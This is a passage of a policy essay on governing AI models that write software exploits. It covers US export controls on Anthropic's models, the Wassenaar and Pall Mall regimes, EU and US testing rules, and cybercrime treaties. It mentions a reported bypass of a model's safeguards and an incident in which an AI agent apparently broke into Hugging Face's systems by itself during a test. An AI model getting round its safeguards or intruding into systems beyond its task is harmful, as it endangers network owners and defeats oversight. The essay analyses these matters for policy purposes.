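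The administration and Anthropic gave very different accounts of why the controls were imposed. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. It later gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight completed it.

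If those tests are right, the order kept foreigners from something they could easily get elsewhere. The government still had some reason to worry. Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic ranked above every other model at exploiting vulnerabilities. A technique that partly bypassed the safeguards might have led to one that bypassed more of them. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find a universal bypass eventually.

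On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. It allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, those organisations' foreign employees and its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under export controls. Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards but returned first because the government had approved its users. This was a form of tiered access in which the government chose who belonged in the upper tier.

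The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day, though Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for official tests. A treaty on exploit-writing models would require much the same, and the United States got these promises from one developer in under three weeks.

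### How far the law reaches

The letter rested on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for fearing this. But it finds no precedent for using such a provision to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

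Using a model over the internet may also not count as an export. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that legislators did not think BIS already had that power.

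According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce would probably reply that access to a model might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a rival can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from them.

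Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". He suggests that Commerce could treat dangerous outputs as the export, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. A working exploit is much more likely to fit that definition than most of what a model writes. But a rule about outputs would justify blocking all foreign users only if the developer's filters could not be trusted to block those outputs, and the two sides disputed whether they could.

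An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left the question open. The claim that producer states can act under existing law is therefore only partly true in the United States, where the law clearly covers model weights but covers the hosted services that most people use only under a disputed interpretation. Congress could settle the question by passing the bill.

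### Acting without published criteria

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic could not have checked whether the government would find it acceptable, because the government had published no capability threshold, no test and no limit on how easily users could bypass safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other developers' models with comparable abilities. Because Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, outsiders could not tell whether the government was managing a risk or punishing the company.

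An export rule also sorts people by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether they mean harm. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 without a licence, and a foreign spy could have done the same through an American account. The privacy association IAPP suspects that the government targeted foreigners only because export control was the one legal tool immediately available.

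American policy still lacked clear criteria after the episode. In early July Fortune (2026) described it as a licensing regime with "opaque rules apparently being invented on the fly". An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that in October outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A secret framework is of little use as an international standard because allies cannot adopt or enforce criteria they cannot read.

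This is a correctable fault in how the United States used its power. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that concern it and publish them in its holding category for new technologies. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) calls for an intermediate option. Even Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that it follows a clear statutory process.

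### The Wassenaar Arrangement and "intrusion software"

Allied governments have already tried to write export rules for hacking tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that keep common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. Founded in 1996, it replaced COCOM, through which Western states had coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar is not legally binding. The members agree on the lists by consensus, then each one puts them into its own law and decides which exports to license. Russia can block changes because it is a member, and China does not belong to the group.

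In December 2013 the members added controls aimed at companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software also had to either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal path so that it would run instructions from outside, as many exploits do.

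The members controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They exempted the software itself because they did not want to criminalize people who carried infected laptops across a border. The control on technology caused most of the trouble, because "technology" includes know-how, such as an explanation of how to exploit a flaw.

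When BIS proposed an American version in May 2015, security researchers protested. The draft required a licence for every destination except Canada, with a presumption of refusal for tools that had or supported zero-day exploits. Researchers pointed out that they might need a licence to show a foreign software maker how its own product could be attacked. A multinational might need one before its engineers in two countries could discuss a bug. Google said it might have to apply for thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. That autumn, uncertainty about the Wassenaar rules led Hewlett-Packard to pull out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers revealed flaws so that makers could fix them.

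BIS dropped the draft, and the United States renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and the exchange of information needed to respond to a cyber incident from the technology controls. They also narrowed the software entry by changing "operation" and "communication" to "command and control". The United States published its own rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original decision, with a broad exception for legitimate security work.

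Attackers and defenders use the same techniques, so a rule that only describes the code can't separate them. The 2017 exemptions worked better because they depended on what people were doing with the information. A rule on exploit-writing models should likewise protect a defender who uses one to find a flaw and then sends the software's maker a working exploit as proof. Drafters should also consult security researchers before agreeing on a text, since the earlier one took four years to repair.

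The existing entries would probably not cover a model like Mythos Preview. A model that writes exploits does generate intrusion software in the ordinary sense, but the entries cover only tools "specially designed" or modified to do so, and Mythos Preview's skill was a by-product of general training. A new entry would have to refer to a model's measured ability instead of its designer's purpose.

National discretion over licences is a further weakness. Italy applied the Wassenaar controls through EU law and still gave the spyware company Hacking Team a licence covering dozens of countries. It revoked the licence only in 2016, the year after leaked files exposed the firm's sales to repressive governments. Allies that agreed on a list of dangerous models could still differ widely over who should get them.

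### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France took a different approach to the same trade in February 2024, when they launched the Pall Mall Process, where governments, companies and civil-society groups discuss commercial hacking, including spyware, hackers for hire and the market in exploits. In April 2025 more than twenty states backed a voluntary code of practice that asks them to oversee their own agencies' use of hacking tools and avoid buying from irresponsible vendors, as well as to use export controls. China and Russia have not joined.

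This fills a gap in export licensing, because governments are the main customers for the best exploits and a licence binds only the seller. However, the process was designed around specialist vendors. A government that can have a general-purpose model write exploits may no longer need a broker, and rules about choosing vendors carefully would then not apply to it. The code's standards for states' own hacking could still cover this case if states applied them to exploits from any source.

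### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban some exports and require licences for others. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the bans would cover core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data. They would also cover AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. These categories depend on a model's training data and users, so a model that can write exploits could fall outside both.

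AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' access through programming interfaces. The June order did almost the reverse, cutting off access to models whose weights had stayed in the country. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Kimi K3, whose weights were due for release in July, would therefore stay available. A simplified licence might at least let officials test a new open-weight model for exploit-writing before its release, if they chose to.

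The list is still a draft, but exporters have had to register some transfers under it in advance since the day of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

| Control | What it covers | Remote use of a hosted model | Published weights | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar entries, 2013 | Tools specially designed to generate, deliver or control intrusion software | Left to national law | Exempt if in the public domain | In force through members' own laws |
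| US weight rule, January 2025 | Weights of closed models above 10²⁶ operations | Not covered | Exempt | Abandoned in May 2025 |
| US letter, June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Covered | Neither model had any | Withdrawn on 30 June |
| China's draft list, October 2026 | 23 AI technologies, including their deployment abroad | Exempt if through a programming interface | Exempt if already public | Draft, with advance registration |

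Of these controls, only China's draft might let officials review an open-weight model before its release. Producer states could make such a review compulsory by requiring developers to obtain a licence before publishing the weights of any model above a stated level of exploit-generation ability. In the United States, this rule would face constitutional objections. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

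### The failure of the encryption controls

In the 1990s, the United States tried to stop the spread of strong encryption by classifying it as a munition and restricting its export. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the controls failed. Knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source code, industry lobbied against the restrictions, and the government had largely dismantled them by 2000. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages back into a working program.

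The controls also did lasting damage to security at home. To sell abroad, American companies built browsers and servers that could use deliberately weak "export-grade" keys. In 2015, long after the restrictions ended, researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted these keys, and that an attacker could force a connection to use them. Withholding exploit-finding models from foreign defenders carries a similar risk, since American companies run a lot of software that people in other countries maintain.

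Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, think that controls on models will fail for much the same reason. They grant that a model with strong offensive abilities could give a hostile actor a real advantage if its guardrails failed. But they argue that foreign users will turn to alternatives, and they note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after the June order. Z.ai must have started building the model before the order, though the order did help promote it. They also estimate that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading American labs are foreign-born. Not all of these people are foreign nationals under the export rules, but a long ban would deny many of those who build safeguards access to the model they are meant to protect.

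The comparison with encryption applies to only part of the problem. An encryption method fits on a few pages, and a competent programmer anywhere can implement it. A frontier model takes enormous computing power to train, and the developer can keep the only copies on its own servers. This is why one letter could get Fable 5 switched off everywhere, which no American official could have done to PGP. People can still gain access without permission. According to Just Security, at least one group had done so with Mythos Preview by the spring of 2026, through one of Anthropic's vendors.

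Export controls on a model resemble those on encryption much more closely once someone publishes an equally capable model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can then work only at "the right chokepoints". For exploit-writing, the July test of Kimi K3 offers a rough way to tell when licences for a given generation of closed models have stopped being useful. When an open-weight model can take over as many of those 41 targets as the closed models did, attackers won't need a licence, and the requirement will mostly slow down defenders.

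## The case for national laws joined by shared tests

An export licence controls who abroad may use a model, but it does not make the developer test the model or fix its safeguards before selling it at home. Only a state's own law can do that, because only a state can use courts and fines to make a company on its territory comply. Even a treaty would need such laws to bind companies, so some reformers would start with national laws. Each country would require tests of exploit-writing models and accept the other countries' results, an arrangement called mutual recognition.

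Regulators already use foreign counterparts' checks for aircraft and medicines. Under an agreement in force since 2011, American and European aviation authorities rely on much of each other's work when they certify an aircraft, so the manufacturer does not have to repeat every test. For medicines, the two sides accept each other's factory inspections, but each decides for itself whether to approve a drug. Governments could likewise share test results for AI models while each makes its own decision about release.

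Countries with similar laws could begin without waiting for China or other countries, and each could tighten its rules as models improved. A recognition agreement can also be a treaty, as the aviation agreement is. Governments would then have to at least accept one another's sound test results and warn one another when their own methods changed.

Recognition can take years, though, and it can spread mistakes. The EU and the United States signed their first agreement on medicine inspections in 1998 but did not fully put one into practice until 2019, after American officials had assessed the EU's national inspectorates one by one. In aviation, foreign regulators largely accepted the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, although the US authority had left much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. After two crashes killed 346 people, the European regulator did its own review before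 letting the aircraft fly again.

In computer security, more than thirty countries also accept one another's certificates for products such as firewalls under the Common Criteria, a shared set of testing rules. In 2014 they limited this recognition mostly to basic levels of testing and to products tested against a jointly written specification. Deep searches for a product's weaknesses depend heavily on the tester's skill, as do measurements of how well a model writes exploits.

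### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act compels some developers to test their models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model (including by attacking its safeguards), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered.

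A Code of Practice fills in the details of the Act, and developers can sign it to show that they comply. Those that don't sign, such as Meta, which refused in July 2025, must show compliance another way. The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, names four risks that every signatory must assess. One is "cyber offence", which includes making serious attacks much easier through "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling".

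The Code also deals with weak scaffolds, at least on paper. Testers must get as much out of a model as the relevant attackers could, using comparable tools and computing power. They should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and should get at least 20 working days for most tests. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one already assessed or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

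The Code sets no common limit on acceptable risk. Each signatory writes its own criteria, so two companies could get the same result on an exploit test and reach opposite decisions. A developer must send the Commission a report on the model before release but does not need the Commission's approval.

The European Commission can act after a model is released. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A recall is a serious threat for a hosted model, since the developer can switch off its European service within hours, but it would come too late for an open-weight model because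 others would already have downloaded copies.

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter doubted that the Commission had enough staff for the job. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and pointed to the UK's institute as an example. That institute head-hunts researchers and pays far more than normal government salaries, although it has no regulation to enforce. The experts had drafted the chapter for only 5 to 15 companies, but the 10²⁵ threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They therefore urged the Commission to raise it or consider thresholds based on what models can do.

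### The American order and its unpublished test

The United States, unlike the EU, has chosen a threshold based on hacking ability, but no federal law requires developers to submit their models for testing. Under the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials measure a model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, decides at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer can then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order's terms, none of this authorises mandatory licensing.

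NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order still creates a government benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous, which is what a mandatory regime would need most. That is a fair point, and a law could later require developers to have their models tested against this benchmark.

The White House completed the accompanying framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Only participating companies were to see the details, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

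### Why critics call it licensing

In October Conner called the American arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in the online journal Lawfare. The argument, which Conner had made at length for the Center for American Progress in August, rests on what happened after the order. Ten days after disclaiming any licensing, the administration imposed the export controls on Anthropic. OpenAI had planned an open launch of its model GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said it was limiting access at the government's request. On 8 July news came that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release.

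No law required OpenAI to wait, but the company had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market. A company in that position would probably treat a request to wait as an order.

People who otherwise disagree about regulation have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the order in reality established an involuntary preapproval system. Adam Thierer of R Street, which usually opposes regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor had.

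Their description fits the effect, but the difference between a licence and an informal request still matters. A company refused a licence under a statute can usually see the criteria and go to court. OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no formal refusal to appeal. Allies also cannot build mutual recognition on a practice that the next administration could drop without repealing a law.

### Has Congress acted?

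Congress has not passed a law that requires these tests. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed this to a lack of consensus and President Trump's opposition to regulation. Opponents of new laws can also argue that CAISI already tests models before release by voluntary agreement, as Loesel (2026) points out in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*.

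The administration has continued to rely on promises. On 30 September, six companies signed a Joint Commitment on independent audits and internal controls, including controls to stop their models from hacking into other systems. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

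More ambitious bills appeared in the same week. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three: the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR goes furthest by requiring developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model. SAFE AI is only a discussion draft.

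California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier safety. California's law is already in force and carries penalties. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticises the state laws because they require developers to publish safety frameworks but don't ensure that the frameworks are adequate. A developer could comply by publishing a weak plan for managing exploit-writing risks and following it.

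### What the companies propose

Three large AI companies have asked for federal testing laws, and they disagree most about what should happen when a model fails.

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory before release. Khan (2026) reviews it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and finds that CAISI could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would not stop any release. The blueprint would also have federal law displace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress might do this before the federal tests exist, leaving no working rules in the meantime. OpenAI would gain from the exchange because it would escape state laws and accept a federal test that could not keep its products off the market.

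Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants evaluators to work inside the laboratories, the government to have power to block risky training, and developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Anthropic also has an interest in these measures, because a compulsory wait favours whoever is ahead and a statute with clear criteria would protect the company from another order like the one in June. But Anthropic has ranked its own model above all others at exploiting vulnerabilities, so a regulator with the power to block releases might well use it on Anthropic first.

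Microsoft makes the most detailed proposal for mutual recognition. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government tests of the most advanced models before release. Governments would agree on compatible test specifications, standards of evidence and evaluator qualifications, and would hold joint exercises. They would then recognise one another's assessments "where requirements and methods are equivalent". Microsoft sells software in nearly every country and would save a lot of money if one test counted in many of them. It also wants governments to build on practices the industry has already developed, which would benefit companies that helped to develop them.

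ARI, which does not sell AI models, proposes that government examiners test models in five compulsory subjects, including hacking ability. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development or release. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. The rules would also cover models that a company uses only internally, such as those behind the Hugging Face break-in.

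For exploit-writing models, the most important difference is the power to block a release. If a developer may release a model that fails a test, the test warns defenders but does not keep the model from attackers.

### What the institutes have done together

The AI security institutes are the obvious bodies to run shared tests. Ten members, including the United States, the UK, Japan, Singapore and the EU, launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024. In its first joint exercise, several institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in different languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In the cybersecurity part of a later exercise, published in July 2025, teams ran AI agents on hacking puzzles and studied how the test settings affected the scores.

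The British and American institutes have gone further by testing models jointly. In late 2024 they tested two closed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, on hacking and other subjects, and they later examined Kimi K3. This is useful practice for mutual recognition, but the institutes were working out how to measure, and no release legally depended on the results.

Most AI safety institutes can test a model, but a regulator has to give the result legal effect. Under a 2024 statement of intent from a summit in Seoul, such institutes do research, testing and guidance, as LawAI, a legal research group, notes in discussing Germany's plans for an institute of its own. The German government has yet to decide whether that institute will deal mainly with cybersecurity or with AI safety more broadly.

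The rules that regulators would apply also differ. Khan observes that the EU's Code, the American state laws and CAISI's agreements do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. Agreeing on definitions alone can take years. In 2022 the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later it still had not settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report.

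### One model in three jurisdictions

Suppose an American company finishes a model that writes exploits about as well as Mythos Preview and wants to sell it in the United States, the EU and the UK. As of December 2026, it would face these rules:

| Place | Duty to test | Who tests | Threshold for hacking ability | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None in federal law | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Classified | Informal pressure, or an export order |
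| European Union | Yes, under the AI Act | The developer and, under the Code, outside evaluators | Set by each developer | Recall and fines after release |
| United Kingdom | By agreement only | The AI security institute | None in law | None for the institute |

If governments don't recognize each other's tests, the company gives American officials access for 30 days, hires outside evaluators for the EU, who take 20 working days, and lets the British institute test for about as long. One after another, these tests take around twelve weeks. Running them together cuts this to about a month, but then three outside teams have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards at the same time, which gives a thief more places to steal it from.

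American and European test results may not agree either. An American team with an excellent scaffold might use a model to take control of 20 out of 41 test programs, while EU evaluators with a poorer scaffold manage 4 with the same model. The NSA might decide that the model is covered, while in Europe the company could truthfully report a score below its own limit and release the model. The Europeans could not find out why the scores differed, because the American test is secret.

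If the three governments recognize one another's tests, they agree beforehand on the target programs, the scaffold, the computing budget and the number of attempts. CAISI tests the model with its safeguards switched off, then tests the safeguards separately. The British institute and the EU's evaluators rerun a few targets to check CAISI's results. All three governments get the full report within about a month, and each applies its own law to it. The EU might demand stronger safeguards, while the United States might accept a release to selected defenders.

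The company saves time and fewer people handle the model without its safeguards, but a mistake in the agreed scaffold gives three governments the same wrong result. Rerunning the test on a few targets would catch careless work but not reveal that a better scaffold could have doubled the score. Each government should therefore keep some tests of its own, as the European aviation regulator learned to do after the 737 MAX crashes.

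EU law already leaves some room for this. Signatories of the Code may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same matters. Outside evaluators must be qualified and independent of the developer, but the Code's definition does not require them to be European, so a test by CAISI might count. American secrecy is a harder problem. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", and a developer that received a classified result might not be allowed to pass it on to the EU. A workable agreement would probably need a second test that all the partners could see, even if the NSA kept its own.

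### China and states without a law

National laws do little to constrain a developer in a country that declines to pass one. The American framework relies on companies wanting the government's goodwill, which gives it no leverage over Chinese laboratories. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the consultant Joseph Hoefer told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to two families of Chinese open models. The framework also expressly excludes open models after their release.

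EU law reaches further, because a Chinese company that offers a powerful model in Europe has the same duties as an American one. Publishing the weights does not exempt a model that poses systemic risk. But the EU can only punish the company or bar it from the European market. Criminals anywhere, including in Europe, could keep using the copies they had downloaded.

Shared testing can cover some models that the law cannot. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 without needing a Chinese law, and their results showed defenders roughly how far it lagged behind the best closed models. If the institutes did this for every major open model, software makers would get an early warning when one caught up, though only after its release unless the developer cooperated.

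China could also introduce its own test without signing an international agreement. Since 2023 it has required public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. That assessment mostly covers the content of a model's answers, but officials could add a test for exploit generation. Other governments would then have to decide whether to believe the results.

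The United States is the more immediate gap because it has most of the strongest models and no federal testing law. Mutual recognition would give American companies a reason to want such a law, since tests done at home would count abroad and companies could avoid repeating them in each market. That incentive does not work on a developer that gives its model away, or on a government that wants the exploits for itself. But a treaty that China or the United States refused to sign would have the same gap, and national laws could protect people in the meantime.

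## The case for stronger defences instead of limits on models

Treaties, export licences and national testing laws would limit what developers may build, sell or publish. Opponents of such limits want governments to focus instead on getting software flaws fixed faster and prosecuting the people who exploit them. They expect attackers to get capable models eventually, and they think a well-maintained network can withstand most attacks that use those models.

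### Old flaws and stolen passwords

In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread through an exploit that the NSA had reportedly developed and lost control of. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but the worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, mostly because their owners had not installed the fix. It also disrupted hospitals across England for the same reason.

Limits on exploit-writing models would not stop the many intruders who need no exploit, such as those who use stolen passwords. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute most successful intrusions to basic security failings. In its 2025 report on data breaches, the US telecoms company Verizon found that attackers had got in through a software vulnerability in about a fifth of cases and with stolen passwords in slightly more.

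In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that attackers have never been short of ways to break in. He recalls that the testers his employers hired to attack their networks succeeded "to an alarming degree". If a shortage of zero-days had been holding criminals back, he reasons, AI should have caused a surge in breaches by now, and he sees none. He concludes that more exploits would add little to what attackers can do. He expects defenders to gain much more, because a company might eventually use a hundred AI agents for each human security engineer.

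The absence of a surge is weaker evidence than it seems, because Saxe was writing in June 2026, when only vetted organisations had access to the models that were best at writing exploits. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who also opposes the restrictions, said that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The absence of a surge may therefore mean that weaker models do little harm, or that withholding the stronger ones worked. Woodward and Rogoyski also think that a shortage of skilled people has been the main limit on the number of attacks, and that AI is removing that limit. If they are right, defenders will face more intruders, even if each one uses a known technique.

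### Who gets the tools

After the June export order, Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to reverse it. Nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter called the order a "unilateral disarmament" of Western defenders, as iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports. Many signatories used other AI models daily to audit software, including a Chinese model that attackers could use regardless of American licensing.

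Saxe adds that nobody can predict which defenders will have useful ideas. Graduate students and professors did much of the early work on fuzzing (feeding a program odd inputs until it crashes) and on generating exploits automatically. A programme for selected companies would leave most such people out. He also argues that defenders gained from Metasploit, a free toolkit for running exploits, and Kali Linux, an operating system with hacking tools preinstalled, despite earlier scares over both. But Metasploit mostly packages exploits for flaws that are already public, so its history is a poor guide to a model that finds new ones.

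*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a US foreign-policy institute, argues that restricted access lets a few companies and agencies decide who may use the best models and what answers they get. Project Glasswing began with 11 partners and about 40 other organisations. American Action Forum's *The Mythos Breakthrough* reports criticism that this left everyone else exposed.

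One of Stimson's examples is the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic passed requests on risky subjects to a weaker model and told users it had done so, but when it suspected distillation, it made the switch without telling them. AI researchers objected, and within two days Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. Stimson does not accuse the company of malice, but fears that a less scrupulous one could use the same methods. It also notes that a government can use model reviews and export controls to punish companies it dislikes.

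This is a strong objection to restrictions that officials or companies impose at their own discretion, but a weaker one to a law with published criteria and a right of appeal.

### Punishing the break-in

Countries can also punish people who misuse a model instead of restricting the model. Two treaties already take this approach to computer crime, and both apply whichever tools the criminal used.

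The older one is the Budapest Convention of 2001. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) requires each party to make it a crime to enter a computer system without right, intercept private data, damage data or seriously hinder a system. Breaking in with an AI model is therefore as illegal as breaking in by hand. The convention had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, and another 13 states had been invited to join, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The United States is a party, but China and Russia are not. The convention has also influenced states outside it, and CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* counts 134 states whose criminal law largely matches it.

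Article 6 of the convention covers people who make, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for these crimes and intend someone to use it to commit them. The drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but prosecutors could hardly ever have proved that. They also decided against covering every tool, because guilt would then have depended on intent alone. According to the explanatory report, their compromise will "usually exclude dual-use devices". The article also protects authorised security testing.

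A general-purpose model like Mythos Preview would fall outside Article 6. Someone who retrained an open-weight model to break into networks and sold it to criminals would probably be guilty under the article. However, a state can join the convention and opt out of the rule on programs altogether.

The General Assembly adopted the newer treaty, the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. Its text, in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), has almost the same offences and the same opt-out as the older one. It gives security researchers little extra protection, because recognising their work is only a measure that a state "may" take, within the limits of its own law.

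The UN Cybercrime Convention is not yet in force. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries have signed it, but only three have ratified it and 40 ratifications are needed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, and Azerbaijan has already narrowed the offence on tools to acts that cause serious harm. China and Russia have signed the convention, but the United States has not.

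Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a protocol that would add offences to the UN Cybercrime Convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that Russia wants to add the criminal use of AI, and that China wants to add the use of AI to deliberately spread false information. Anjum and Abdalla argue that the convention already covers crimes committed with AI, so states should first show what it misses. The UK would ask whether the convention is insufficient and whether other treaties leave a real gap. The EU, Norway and New Zealand also urge restraint.

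The existing offences are enough when a person uses a model to break into a network, but they are hard to apply when an AI agent breaks in by itself, because both conventions require intent. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the intrusion at Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame human failures, since the company had reduced the models' safeguards and had not isolated the test properly. Neither convention makes such carelessness a crime. The Budapest Convention can make a company liable for poor supervision, but only if a person under the company's authority committed an offence for the company's benefit.

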